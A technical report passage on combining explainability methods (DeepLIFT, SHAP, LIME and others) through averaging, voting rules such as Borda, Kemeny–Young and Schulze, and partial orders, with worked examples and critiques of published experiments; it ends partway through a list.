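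Their ensemble combines DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. It ranks each method's features by absolute score, with 1 as the most important, and takes a weighted mean of the three ranks. A method's rank for a feature gets more weight when its score for that feature is close to zero. The ensemble then multiplies this mean by $1 + 0.15\,n$, where $n$ is the number of methods that disagree on the feature's sign.

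Suppose all the weights are equal. A feature that every method ranks third has a mean rank of 3, but if one method disagrees about its sign, the penalty raises this to 3.45. A feature ranked fourth, fourth and second, with no disagreement about sign, has a mean of 3.33 and so ranks above it. The penalty is proportional to the mean rank, so it has little effect at the top of the list, where a feature that every method ranks first moves only from 1 to 1.15. The output doesn't include signs, so a reader can't see which features the methods disagree about.

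The penalty did not reliably improve stability. The researchers called an explanation robust if both its own score and the score predicted from similar cases reached 0.80. On three datasets, the ensemble had a larger share of robust explanations than a plain mean of the scores, including 79.1% against 53.5% on ocean data. The plain mean did better on four, including 56.5% against 7.5% on white wine, and neither had any robust explanations on the mushroom data. The common threshold may disadvantage the ensemble, which often needed a lower one.

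A combination can be more stable than its most stable member, although Vascotto and colleagues state that it can't. In the example with methods A and B, each method's ranking after the change has a correlation of 0.5 with its ranking before, while the average's ranking doesn't change. Their claim does hold in their own experiments, including those in a sequel, *Beyond single-model XAI* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025).

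The sequel averages explanations of three models (a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network), each with its own attribution method. On all five datasets, the averaged explanation had a lower stability score than the mean of its three members. On white wine, for example, it scored 66.7 against their mean of 76.4, where 100 is perfect stability. The guarantee for averaged distances doesn't extend to correlations between rankings. Vascotto and colleagues recommend the average as a conservative explanation, but like any average over models, it doesn't describe any single model.

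Both papers concern natural variation only. The 2024 paper leaves tests against deliberate manipulation to future work.

### Stability is not correctness

A correct explanation sometimes has to change a lot after a tiny change in the input. For example, if a model outputs the larger of two features, its gradient is (1, 0) at the input (1.00, 0.99) and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1.00). The gradient is correct at both points, though the two values are 1.41 apart. Averaging it with a method that always returns (0.5, 0.5) gives (0.75, 0.25) at the first point and (0.25, 0.75) at the second, which halves the change but misstates the slopes at both points.

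The gradient would score poorly on sensitivity measures even though it accurately reflects what the model does. Similarly, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual measures largely ignore differences in the model's outputs, so they can reveal a weakness in the network rather than in the attribution method. But comparing outputs wouldn't be enough in this example, because the output is 1.00 at both points.

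An unstable explanation can be a useful warning about the prediction. On a credit dataset called heloc, Vascotto and colleagues found that three similarly accurate networks disagreed about the predicted class in 44% of the cases with unstable explanations, compared with 18% of the others. On a dataset of dried beans, the rates were similar (4.4% and 4.7%). Where the pattern holds, smoothing the explanation would remove the warning.

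Optimising for stability makes the problem worse, because a map that always highlighted the centre of the image would get all the weight. Guided backpropagation, a less extreme case, was the most stable single method on three of the five networks, but Sarpong and Commey report that it responds too little when the model's weights are randomised. Part of its stability may come from image features, such as edges, that it would highlight for almost any network.

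The published plots don't show how much the stability-fitted combination relied on guided backpropagation, because their weights were fitted to infidelity and stability together. In a separate experiment on 100 images and a ResNet18, Decker and colleagues added methods one at a time. Average sensitivity fell from 0.52 to 0.43 when they added guided backpropagation to DeepLIFT and VarGrad, and four more methods lowered it only to 0.41. This indirectly suggests that guided backpropagation mattered a great deal, although methods added later generally have less room to help.

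An explanation should change a lot when someone randomises the network, but an average of several methods can't change more than the method that changes most. This follows from the same inequality that limits how far the average moves when the input changes. Decker and colleagues show in an appendix how to score the response to randomisation, but they don't optimise it in their experiments. Fitting the averaging weights to that score alone would select a single method.

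The faithfulness results are mixed. In the infidelity tests, which used a different group of seven methods, weights fitted to stability did worse than the best single method on four of five networks and about the same on the fifth (0.366 against 0.367). In the stability tests, weights fitted to infidelity were less stable than plain averaging on four of the five networks. Yet the stability-fitted weights did best on the ROAD removal test, so stable combinations aren't necessarily unfaithful. A user who wants a steadier explanation should first drop any method that fails the randomisation check, and then measure faithfulness separately.

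## What changes when rankings are combined instead of scores?

Averaging scores requires a common scale, and the average depends on how the scores are rescaled. Combining rankings avoids that choice but discards the scores' sizes, signs and total. A voting rule merges the rankings, with attribution methods as the voters and features as the candidates. Different rules can put different features first given the same votes, and each rule reliably recovers the true ranking only if the methods' errors follow a particular pattern.

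### What an order keeps and what it loses

Rankings from SHAP and LIME can be combined despite their different units, because multiplying all of a method's scores by the same positive number doesn't change its ranking. Ranking by absolute value also stops opposite signs from cancelling. Vascotto and colleagues give the example of a feature that three methods score $v$, $v$ and $-2v$. Its mean score is zero although every method found an effect, while its rank by absolute value still reflects that effect.

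Combining rankings instead of scores loses information, as the loan applicant from the start shows. Compared with the average applicant, the contributions were 2 for income, −3 for debt and −5 for years in the job, so the order by absolute value is job, debt, income. That order doesn't show that income counted in the applicant's favour, that job history weighed two and a half times as much as income, or that the contributions add up to −6. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both guarantee that contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, but a merged ranking has no such total.

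Ranks also remove differences in scale between methods but not between features. For the model $3a + b$, switching $b$ from centimetres to metres moved $b$ to the top of the average of the gradient and the two contribution rows. The switch also reverses a vote among the same three, from two to one for $a$ to two to one for $b$.

### Four rules, one set of rankings

Suppose five methods rank three features. Three methods return the order A, B, C, and two return B, C, A.

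The Borda count gives a feature one point for every feature ranked below it and adds up the points across methods. Here A gets 2 points from each of three methods and none from the others, for a total of 6. B gets 1 point from three methods and 2 points from the other two, for a total of 7. C gets 2. The Borda order is B, A, C, which is also the order by average rank.

Reciprocal rank fusion, which researchers devised to merge lists of search results, also awards points by position, but the points fall off as a fraction:

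$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{j} \frac{1}{c + r_j(i)}$$

Here $r_j(i)$ is the rank that method $j$ gives feature $i$, and $c$ is a constant, usually 60. With $c = 60$, B ranks narrowly ahead of A, 0.0812 to 0.0809. With $c = 0$, A ranks ahead of B, 3.67 to 3.5. The two features tie at $c = 1$, so which one ranks first depends on the choice of $c$.

The Kemeny–Young rule selects the feature order that differs least from the methods' orders. For each method, it counts the pairs of features that the candidate order and the method rank in opposite order, then adds up these counts.

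| Candidate order | Pairs reversed from A, B, C (three methods) | Pairs reversed from B, C, A (two methods) | Total disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 1 | 11 |

Kemeny–Young chooses A, B, C. Checking every order is easy for three features but impractical for 20, which have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders. No fast exact algorithm is known for the general case, so software for large problems often uses approximations.

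The Schulze method draws an arrow from one feature to another when most attribution methods rank the first higher, and the arrow's strength is the number of methods in that majority. A path of several arrows is as strong as its weakest arrow. One feature ranks above another if the strongest path from it to the other is stronger than the strongest path back. In this example, A has arrows of strength 3 to both B and C, and no arrow leads back to A, so A ranks first. The running time grows only as the cube of the number of features. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) counts more than 200 organisations that use the method for their elections.

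A wins every head-to-head comparison, which makes it what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. Kemeny–Young and Schulze always rank such a feature first. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, notes that no rule awarding fixed points by position can guarantee this. Borda penalises A because two methods rank it last, while the majority rules count those two methods only as preferring B and C to A.

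Borda chooses B only because the list includes feature C. Every method ranks C below B, but without C, A would beat B by 3 points to 2. If the user instead split C into two similar features that stay next to each other in every ranking, B's lead over A would grow from 1 point to 3. In an image, the order of two patches could therefore depend on how finely the user divides the background. Schulze proves that adding near-copies of a candidate does not affect his method in this way.

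Arrow's theorem, which Grossi proves in full, covers voting rules that rank three or more candidates. Here the candidates are features and the voters are attribution methods. If a rule ranks one feature above another whenever every method does, and orders any two features using only how the methods order those two, then it always copies the ranking of one fixed method. A rule that uses more than one method therefore has to give up at least one of these two properties.

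Averaging the scores behind the five rankings could put either A or B first. If the three methods return (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) and the two return (0.10, 0.60, 0.30), A averages 0.58 and B averages 0.28. If the three return (0.35, 0.34, 0.31) and the two return (0.02, 0.58, 0.40), A averages 0.22 and B averages 0.44. The rankings are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only the rankings gives the same result in both.

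### When the majorities form a circle

Sometimes no feature wins every head-to-head comparison. Suppose three methods rank the features A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. Each feature gets 3 Borda points, and three orders share the lowest total disagreement, 4. The Schulze method also ties, because the strongest path between any two features has strength 2. Any rule that treats all methods alike and all features alike must tie, since the three features have the same support.

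When the majorities are unequal, indirect paths can decide the order. Suppose three methods rank the features A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. The path from A through B to C has strength 5, and the direct arrow from C to A has strength 4, so A ranks above C even though it loses the direct comparison. The Schulze order is A, B, C. A reader who saw only this order would not learn that four of the seven methods ranked C above A.

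### What has to be true for a vote to find the right order

*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) distinguishes two views of voting. In the first, voters want different things, and the vote is meant to produce a fair compromise. In the second, some candidates really are better, and each vote is a noisy estimate of the true order.

Kemeny–Young is a reasonable compromise whether or not a true order exists. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* treats it as the rank version of an average. The mean minimises the total squared distance to the methods' scores, the median minimises the total absolute distance, and Kemeny–Young minimises the total number of feature pairs ordered differently from the methods' rankings.

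Treating the result as an estimate of the truth takes more. The Marquis de Condorcet proposed the basic model in the eighteenth century. Each voter compares every pair of candidates and gets the order right with probability $p$, which is above one half. All comparisons are independent, and a voter whose answers form a circle starts again. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, write the probability of a ranking $\sigma$, given the true ranking $\sigma^*$, as

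$$\Pr(\sigma \mid \sigma^*) \propto \varphi^{\,d(\sigma,\sigma^*)}, \qquad \varphi = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

where $d$ is the number of reversed pairs. The probability falls exponentially with distance from the truth. For independent methods the probabilities multiply, so the exponents add up, and the most likely true order is the one with the lowest total disagreement. That is the Kemeny–Young order.

In the five-method example, if $p$ is two thirds then $\varphi$ is one half, and each extra disagreement halves the likelihood. If all six orders were equally likely beforehand, the probabilities are now 55% for A, B, C; 28% for B, A, C; and 14% for B, C, A. Even when every assumption holds, the consensus order has a 45% chance of being wrong. Caragiannis and colleagues show that the number of votes needed for reliable recovery grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but users of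 attribution methods can't collect more votes at will.

Borda is the best estimator under a different model of error. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that any rule awarding fixed points by position, including reciprocal rank fusion, gives the most likely answer under some pattern of independent mistakes. In Borda's pattern for three features, a method ranks the truly most important feature first with probability 4/7, second with 2/7 and last with 1/7. Under that pattern, the five rankings are twice as likely if B is the top feature as if A is. But under Condorcet's model with $p$ at two thirds, A is more likely to be the top feature, by 57% to 42%. Choosing a rule therefore implies an assumption about how attribution methods err.

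Conitzer and Sandholm show that three rules based on head-to-head majorities (Copeland, maximin and ranked pairs) are not the best estimator for any pattern of independent, identically distributed mistakes. They also prove that if votes may depend on one another in any way, every rule is the best estimator for some model, so this criterion can no longer be used to choose between rules. They did not examine the Schulze method, but a general result for majority-based rules from Caragiannis and colleagues gives it the weaker guarantee of recovering the true order under Condorcet's model as the number of votes grows without limit.

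The model fits repeated runs of one method much better than results from several methods. In *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*, Chen, Tang and Allen (2025) apply one importance measure to models trained on many random subsets of the data and features, then average the ranks. They prove that the average recovers the true top features if, among other conditions, each run orders any relevant pair correctly more than half the time. They define the true ranking as the one the chosen measure would give without noise, and note that it may differ between methods. So when one method measures a slope and another measures a contribution, the difference between them isn't noise around a shared order.

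### Ten methods, with and without a filter

In work presented at the ESANN conference in April 2026, Xu and colleagues tested whether voting works better when the methods satisfy the noise model. They applied ten attribution methods to two networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, on ImageNet and three sets of medical images. They scored each 14-by-14-pixel patch by the average absolute value of its pixel scores, which removed the signs before the vote.

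Each voting rule had a naive version, which combined all ten methods, and a filtered version, which combined only the top few. The filtered version used the smallest number of methods that passed a check of the noise model. For each image, the researchers measured the distance between each method's ranking and the combined ranking. They compared these distances with the exponential form using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

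The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images. Fidelity is the network's score on the patch-removal test described earlier, which here replaces removed patches with the dataset's mean value. The paper defines the prediction score as the share of predictions that change, but marks lower values as better, which makes sense only if the score is the share that stay the same. Lower is better in every column.

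| | Fidelity, ImageNet | Predictions, ImageNet | Fidelity, DermaMNIST | Predictions, DermaMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Plain averaging, all ten | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Borda, all ten | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Borda, filtered | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, all ten | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, filtered | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
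| Schulze, all ten | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Schulze, filtered | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Kemeny–Young, all ten | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Kemeny–Young, filtered | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Using ranks instead of scores did not help much by itself. On ImageNet, all four rules did worse than the best single method when they combined all ten methods, and Schulze also did worse than plain averaging. With the filter, all four beat the best single method on fidelity in both datasets. The paper's claim of a consistent improvement is still too strong, because on ImageNet the best single method had a better prediction score (0.34, where lower is better) than any filtered rule (0.37 at best).

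Results differ little on the remaining measures. When the researchers instead masked all patches except the top ones, fidelity on ImageNet was 0.61 or 0.62 for every row of the table. When they added noise to the images, the filtered rules' scores usually worsened about as much as the best single method's. But salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) worsened fidelity on DermaMNIST by 0.033 for the best single method and by 0.066 to 0.099 for the filtered rules.

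The choice of which methods to combine mattered more than the choice of rule for combining them. Filtering the methods improved each of the four rules by 0.03 to 0.08 on ImageNet fidelity, and after filtering the rules scored within 0.02 of one another.

### What the filter checks

The true ranking is unknown, so Xu and colleagues measure each method's distance from the combined ranking instead. Their test then checks whether the methods scatter around their own consensus in the expected pattern. Methods that all overrate the same patch could pass just as easily, even though their consensus would be wrong. Passing also means only that the test found no clear departure from the pattern.

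The model gives each ranking a probability that falls exponentially with its distance from the true ranking, but there are more rankings at some distances than at others. With three features, one ranking is at distance 0, two are at distance 1, two at distance 2 and one at distance 3. If $\varphi$ is one half, a method is as likely to be at distance 1 as at distance 0. With hundreds of patches, the imbalance is enormous and typical distances are far from zero. A test that expected the distances to be exponentially distributed would reject rankings that follow the model exactly, and the paper does not explain whether its test corrects for this.

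The distance also has to match the rule. Xu and colleagues mention the $\ell_1$ distance, the sum of the differences in rank, as an example. In the five-method case, the order A, B, C has a total $\ell_1$ distance of 8 from the methods' rankings, while Borda's order B, A, C has a total of 10. If the errors followed a model based on this distance, Borda would return the less likely order.

A larger problem for the comparison is that Xu and colleagues do not say how they chose the "top" methods or how many they kept. If they ranked the methods by fidelity on the same images, the filtered rules and the best single method both benefited from the test results. The filter also drops the weaker methods at the same time as it enforces the noise model. Mahlau and Nolde had already found that plain averages can improve when weak methods are left out. Xu and colleagues report plain averaging only for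 all ten methods, so the gain could come entirely from the selection. Averaging the scores of the same selected methods, with the selection made on separate images, would show whether the votes or the noise model add anything.

In a separate experiment on independence, the researchers trained networks on separate parts of the data, explained each network with different methods, and merged the results. They found no meaningful difference from networks trained on the same data, and concluded that dependence between explanations matters little in practice. But the experiment removed only the dependence that comes from shared training data. The methods still shared gradients and baselines, and a consensus explanation applies all of them to one network.

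Such dependence can decide a vote. The ten methods include both DeepLIFT and its multi-baseline version, DeepLIFT SHAP. If two of the three methods that rank A first in the five-method example were as closely related as these, counting them as one would turn A's majority over B into a tie.

Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka (2015) prove in *Ranked Voting on Social Networks* that rules based on head-to-head majorities, including Kemeny–Young and Schulze, can still find the true order when voters influence one another, even in cases where many points-based rules fail. The proof assumes that the number of voters grows without limit and that their errors centre on the truth. Ten attribution methods fall far short of the first condition, and the errors that gradient methods share when the model's output reaches its ceiling violate the second.

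## When is it better to report only what the methods agree on?

A voting rule ranks every feature, even those the methods disagree on, and the final ranking doesn't show which positions were close. Another option is to report only the statements that all or most methods support and leave the rest open. This suits a user who needs a few reliable statements more than a full ranking, provided every method has passed some quality test. It works badly when one method is poor or when features are strongly correlated.

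### Sets and partial orders, worked by hand

Suppose three methods rank four features, most important first, as abcd, bacd and acbd. The simplest agreement set uses only the top $k$ features of each ranking. With $k = 2$, the lists are {a, b}, {a, b} and {a, c}. The intersection contains the features on every list, the majority set contains those on more than half the lists, and the union contains those on at least one. The union is an agreement set only in a loose sense, because a single method can add a feature to it, but it is useful when missing an important feature is worse than following a false lead.

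These sets depend on $k$. Here, the top-one intersection is empty and the top-three intersection is {a, b, c}. The data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed typically looked at the top 5 to 10 features, which is a practical reason to choose $k$ in that range.

A partial order avoids choosing $k$. It records every pair of features that all the methods put in the same order and leaves the other pairs unranked. All three methods put a ahead of c, and they all put a, b and c ahead of d. The second method puts b ahead of a and the third puts c ahead of b, so b is unranked against a and c.

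Now add a poor fourth method that returns dabc.

| | Three methods | With the fourth method |
|---|---|---|
| Top-two intersection | a | a |
| Top-two majority | a, b | a |
| Top-two union | a, b, c | a, b, c, d |
| Partial order | a ahead of c; a, b and c ahead of d | a ahead of c |
| Borda order | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d |

The partial order loses three of its four statements. The Borda order doesn't change, so its readers would not learn that one method put d first. The intersection would be empty if the fourth method had not put a in its top two, for example if it had returned dcba.

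In the credit-risk models of *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three, the size of the loan relative to the applicant's income. Their rankings of the eight shared features had a Kendall correlation of 0.43, which is compatible with chance ($p = 0.18$). The paper therefore recommends reporting the intersection or union of the top features rather than averaging the scores. But the model had only 17 input columns, so two random top tens would share about six features on average, and eight or more about 5% of the time. The evidence that the methods agree on which features belong in the top ten is therefore modest too.

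Some researchers keep the full list of features and show where the methods agree. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) describes a 2022 scheme for software defect prediction that combines LIME and SHAP and gives more weight to the features they share. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), on detecting depression from brain recordings, merges the channel rankings of several methods and reports an agreement score for each channel. Taking each feature's minimum score across methods gives a graded version of the intersection, and taking the maximum gives a graded version of the union. Researchers also use this approach to combine circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task.

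### The statements that no choice of weights can change

Partial orders are closely related to weighted averages. Suppose every method gives feature $i$ a larger absolute score than feature $j$, and the methods agree on the sign of each feature. Let $\phi_i^k$ be the score that method $k$ gives feature $i$. Then for any positive weights $w_k$,

$$\Big|\sum_k w_k\phi_i^k\Big| = \sum_k w_k|\phi_i^k| > \sum_k w_k|\phi_j^k| = \Big|\sum_k w_k\phi_j^k\Big|$$

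The equalities hold because scores with the same sign can't cancel. Multiplying one method's scores by a positive constant only changes its weight, so the result also holds after any such rescaling. If two methods rank $i$ and $j$ in opposite orders, giving nearly all the weight to either method produces that method's order. The partial order therefore contains exactly the comparisons that don't depend on the weights. An averaged explanation also orders the remaining pairs, but their order depends on the weights.

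Agreement on signs is necessary. If two methods score feature $i$ at 5 and −5 and both score feature $j$ at 1, then $i$ has the larger absolute score under each method, but its average is 0 and $j$'s is 1.

Reporting only the points of agreement can leave out a lot, as the loan applicant from the start of the report shows. The contributions of income, debt and years in the job were 10, −6 and 1 compared with zeros, and 2, −3 and −5 compared with the average applicant. The signs agree for income and debt but not for years in the job. Income outweighs debt in the first case and debt outweighs income in the second, so the partial order ranks no feature above another. The only statements left are that income raised the score and that debt lowered it. Both are true for either baseline, whereas the average of the two sets of contributions describes a comparison that the bank may never have wanted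 to make.

### Partial orders among equally good models

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2023), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, developed partial orders for disagreement between models, with the attribution method held fixed. They choose an error tolerance and consider all models of a given type that fall within it, known as the Rashomon set. They keep only the statements that are true of every model in the set, such as that a feature's contribution is positive or that one feature's contribution is larger than another's. They drop features whose contribution varies in sign between models.

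Their toy problem has four features, and the function to learn is

$$f(x) = -8\cos(x_1 - x_2)\cos(x_1 + x_2) + 1.5\,x_3$$

Swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ leaves the function unchanged, and $x_4$ has no effect. The researchers trained five neural networks, all with small errors, and computed SHAP values at an input where all four features have the same value. A correct explanation should therefore give $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal attributions.

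| | Average SHAP value | Mean rank (3 = most important) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | 4.65 | 2.8 |
| $x_1$ | 3.90 | 2.2 |
| $x_3$ | 2.23 | 1.0 |
| $x_4$ | −0.15 | 0.0 |

Both averages rank $x_2$ above $x_1$. Four of the five networks do too, but the one that reverses them has the second-lowest error. The partial order ranks $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$ but does not rank them against each other, and it omits $x_4$ because the networks disagree about its sign.

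On real data, the partial orders still contained a lot of information. For a census dataset on income, Laberge and colleagues considered every random forest built from at least 798 of 1,000 trained trees. The tolerance allowed an error rate about 3 percentage points above the best one. The statements on which all these forests agreed amounted to 54% of those a single model would have given.

Any two of these forests share at least 596 trees, though, so they should agree more than independently designed models would. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models that made identical predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Models of different types, such as trees and linear models, agreed much less than models of the same type. A partial order built from both types would probably rank far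 fewer pairs of features.

Laberge and colleagues require unanimity, even if 999 models support a claim and one contradicts it. One reason is that weaker rules can give inconsistent orders. Suppose eight of ten rankings are abc, one is bca and one is cab. Nine put a ahead of b, and nine put b ahead of c, but only eight put a ahead of c. A rule that requires 90% agreement would accept the first two statements but reject the third, which follows from them. The other reason is that the model that disagrees passed the same accuracy test as the rest. If it were less accurate, a slightly stricter tolerance would exclude it.

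### What carries over to methods

If every attribution method ranks one feature above another, averaging their ranks preserves that order. The comparisons that all methods agree on also never contradict one another.

The argument for unanimity is weaker for attribution methods than for models. Researchers can measure a model's error on test data and exclude models that perform poorly, but they can't screen attribution methods this way, because nobody knows the true attribution and measures of faithfulness conflict. A method that disagrees with all the others may be wrong, like the one that returned dabc, or it may correctly compute a different target quantity. Users can exclude some bad methods in advance, such as those that fail the randomisation check. Majority rules also limit the influence of a bad method, but they may introduce inconsistencies.

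When attribution methods measure different quantities, what they agree on is easier to interpret than their average. The average of a slope and a contribution has no clear meaning, but "feature a has both a larger slope and a larger contribution than feature c" consists of two claims about the model that can be checked separately.

### Regions and groups in which methods coincide

Some researchers try to remove disagreement instead of leaving out the disputed features. In GRANITE, Herbinger and colleagues start with two explanations that differ in one design choice, such as how they treat interactions or fill in absent features. They measure the gap between the two sets of scores, summed over features and averaged over inputs. GRANITE then splits the data in two where this reduces the gap most, trying up to 40 cut points per feature, and splits each part again. It stops at a chosen depth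 or when the regions get too small, and it undoes splits that bring too little improvement. The method extends the trees used to reduce interactions in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024).

Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on models that predict hourly bicycle rentals from ten features of the time and weather. Splitting on whether it was a working day explained much of the disagreement about the hour, because rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. Across three types of model and four pairs of explanations, splitting into two regions left 21% to 42% of the original disagreement on held-out data. Trees of depth three, which have at most eight regions, left 2% to 16%. The highest of these figures, 11% to 16%, came from comparing two ways of filling in absent features for individual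 predictions.

Methods can agree within a region because restricting the data to that region changes the question they answer. In one of their examples, the model includes $X_3 + 2X_4$, where $X_3$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability and $X_4$ varies around the value of $X_3$. At $X_4 = 1$, a method that fills in absent features from the whole dataset gives $X_4$ a score of 2. A method that fills them in from similar cases gives it about 2.76, because a high $X_4$ also suggests that $X_3$ is 1. Among inputs with $X_3 = 1$, both methods give $X_4$ a score of 0, since 1 is its average value there. The methods now agree, but only about the effect of $X_4$ relative to the average for that group.

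If a region contains only one input, every method gives every feature a score of zero, because the input is its own reference. GRANITE prevents this with a default minimum of 20 inputs per region, but disagreement can still fall partly because scores shrink as regions get smaller. Herbinger and colleagues also warn that many regions may be needed when effects vary smoothly. Their experiments compare closely related explanations, so they don't show that regions would reconcile more different methods, such as SHAP and Grad-CAM.

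Another option is to merge features. Laberge and Ahmad prove in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* that interactions between groups of features cause the disagreements among explanation methods and among measures of faithfulness. Without such interactions, one explanation is best on all the faithfulness measures.

In the loan model of Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, Shapley values and single removals disagreed only about credit history and credit use, which raise the risk only in combination. If the two factors count as one feature, both methods score it at 4, and they already agreed on late payments and recent inquiries. Both sets of scores then add up to the full 9.5 and give the same top reason for the refusal. However, the explanation no longer shows how the two merged factors compare, and merging all the features into one would make the methods agree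 perfectly but provide no information.

### What drops out of an agreement set

Intersections shrink as methods are added. If each method has an 80% chance of listing a feature that really matters, and the methods' omissions are independent, all three of three methods would list it 51% of the time, all five of five 33% and all ten of ten 11%. A majority of five would list it 94% of the time. The same effect appears among models in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, where the SHAP top tens of the five component models shared 8.6 features per pair on average, but only seven features appeared in all five lists.

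The disputed features may also be the ones that matter most to the reader. Laberge and colleagues trained models to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and used them to compare two defendants. One was a 22-year-old Black man with no earlier offences and a risk score of 6, and the other was a 54-year-old white man with three earlier offences and a score of 3. In the best-fitting model, race accounted for part of the gap between their scores. In other models whose loss was at most 2% higher, race had a negative contribution, so it dropped out of the partial order. Age remained the most important feature in every model.

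This supports the claim that the data can be explained without relying on race. But a reader who saw only the partial order could easily conclude that race played no role, even though some of the accurate models used it. An auditor who reports only what attribution methods agree on faces the same problem, because one dissenting method is enough to remove a protected attribute from the report.

Publishing the disputed features in a separate list prevents this. *XALIGN* (2026) displays TreeSHAP (a fast version of SHAP for tree models), KernelSHAP and LIME together so that the analyst can investigate where they conflict. On the German Credit data, the three methods showed similar patterns for loan duration, loan amount and the applicant's checking account. Two of the three are versions of SHAP, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be.

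### Correlated features

*The Attribution Impossibility* explains why correlated features make a complete ranking unreliable. It considers three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution does.
- It is stable if it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features.

When two features are correlated, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run a model that relies more on the second. A complete ranking has to put one of them ahead, say the first. If the ranking is stable, it also puts the first feature ahead for the second model and is unfaithful to that model. A ranking therefore can't be complete, stable and faithful at once. Reporting a tie or a partial order resolves the conflict by giving up completeness.

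The theorem is about retrained models, but its proof assumes only that two sets of scores order the same pair of features differently. The proof therefore also applies to two methods that conflict on a single model, and no complete ranking can match both methods.

Reporting only what the methods agree on can leave many pairs of features unranked. In the paper's simulations, independently trained models reversed the order of correlated features in 16% to 19% of comparisons. Ranking a pair only when the confidence intervals of the two scores didn't overlap reduced this to between 0.2% and 3.1%, but only about 55% of the pairs were ranked. Averaging SHAP values over 25 retrained models ranked all the pairs, with reversals in 3% to 4% of comparisons, so averaging may be the better choice for retrained models. That advantage doesn't extend to averaging different attribution methods, because adding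 methods, unlike adding retrained models, doesn't bring the average closer to a fixed quantity.

An intersection can be empty even when the methods largely agree, because features can be correlated. Suppose an applicant's income and tax payments carry nearly the same information. If one method ranks income first and another ranks tax first, the top-one intersection is empty, although both methods identify the applicant's earnings as most important. Grouping correlated features before comparing the lists would recover this agreement.

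In the credit-risk example, the lender's loan grade depends partly on the interest rate and earlier defaults. A logistic regression gave the interest rate and earlier defaults two of its three largest positive coefficients. The ensemble used the grade instead, so SHAP ranked the interest rate 12th and earlier defaults 16th of 17 features. Keeping only the top features the two models share would leave out earlier defaults, even though they affect the ensemble's decisions through the grade.

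## How do combinations perform when the answer can be checked?

Nobody knows the true attribution for an ordinary trained model, but two kinds of experiment allow an approximate check. In one, researchers write the rule that generates the data and check whether the combined explanation picks out the features in that rule. In the other, they look for the parts of a language model that carry out a task, disable the rest, and measure whether the model still performs it. In both, combinations did better than most of the methods they combined, but had little or no lead over the best single method.

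### Data with a written rule

Banegas-Luna, Martínez-Cortés and Pérez-Sánchez (2023), in *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus*, created four tables of random numbers between 0 and 1, with 1,500 to 2,500 rows and 20 to 75 features. In each table, three or four features determined the outcome and the rest were noise. In the first, a row belonged to class 0 if F2 × F3 / F9 was smaller than F17, and the other 16 features had no effect.

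The researchers trained five kinds of model on each table: nearest neighbours, a random forest, a support vector machine, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. They explained each model with six methods. LIME, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations (which look for changes to the input that would alter the prediction) score the features separately for each prediction. Permutation importance and random forest importance give each feature one score for the whole model. Five models on each of four tables made 20 tests. A combination passed a test if its top five features included every feature in the rule.

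The arithmetic mean was nearly perfect, while the other four existing functions had serious weaknesses:

- The geometric mean multiplies the scores, so a single zero cancels a feature that every other method ranks first. It found some of the right features on the first table and almost none elsewhere.
- The harmonic mean failed every test. It divides the number of methods by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, which goes wrong when signs differ. If two methods give a noise feature scores of 0.10 and −0.11, the result is 2.2, about 20 times the size of either score.
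- The average rank succeeded in 2 of 20 tests. Permutation importance gives many features a score of exactly zero, so their order is arbitrary.
- Voting, which counts how often a feature appears among each method's top few, did better but was unreliable. A noise feature that often came just behind the important ones collected many votes.

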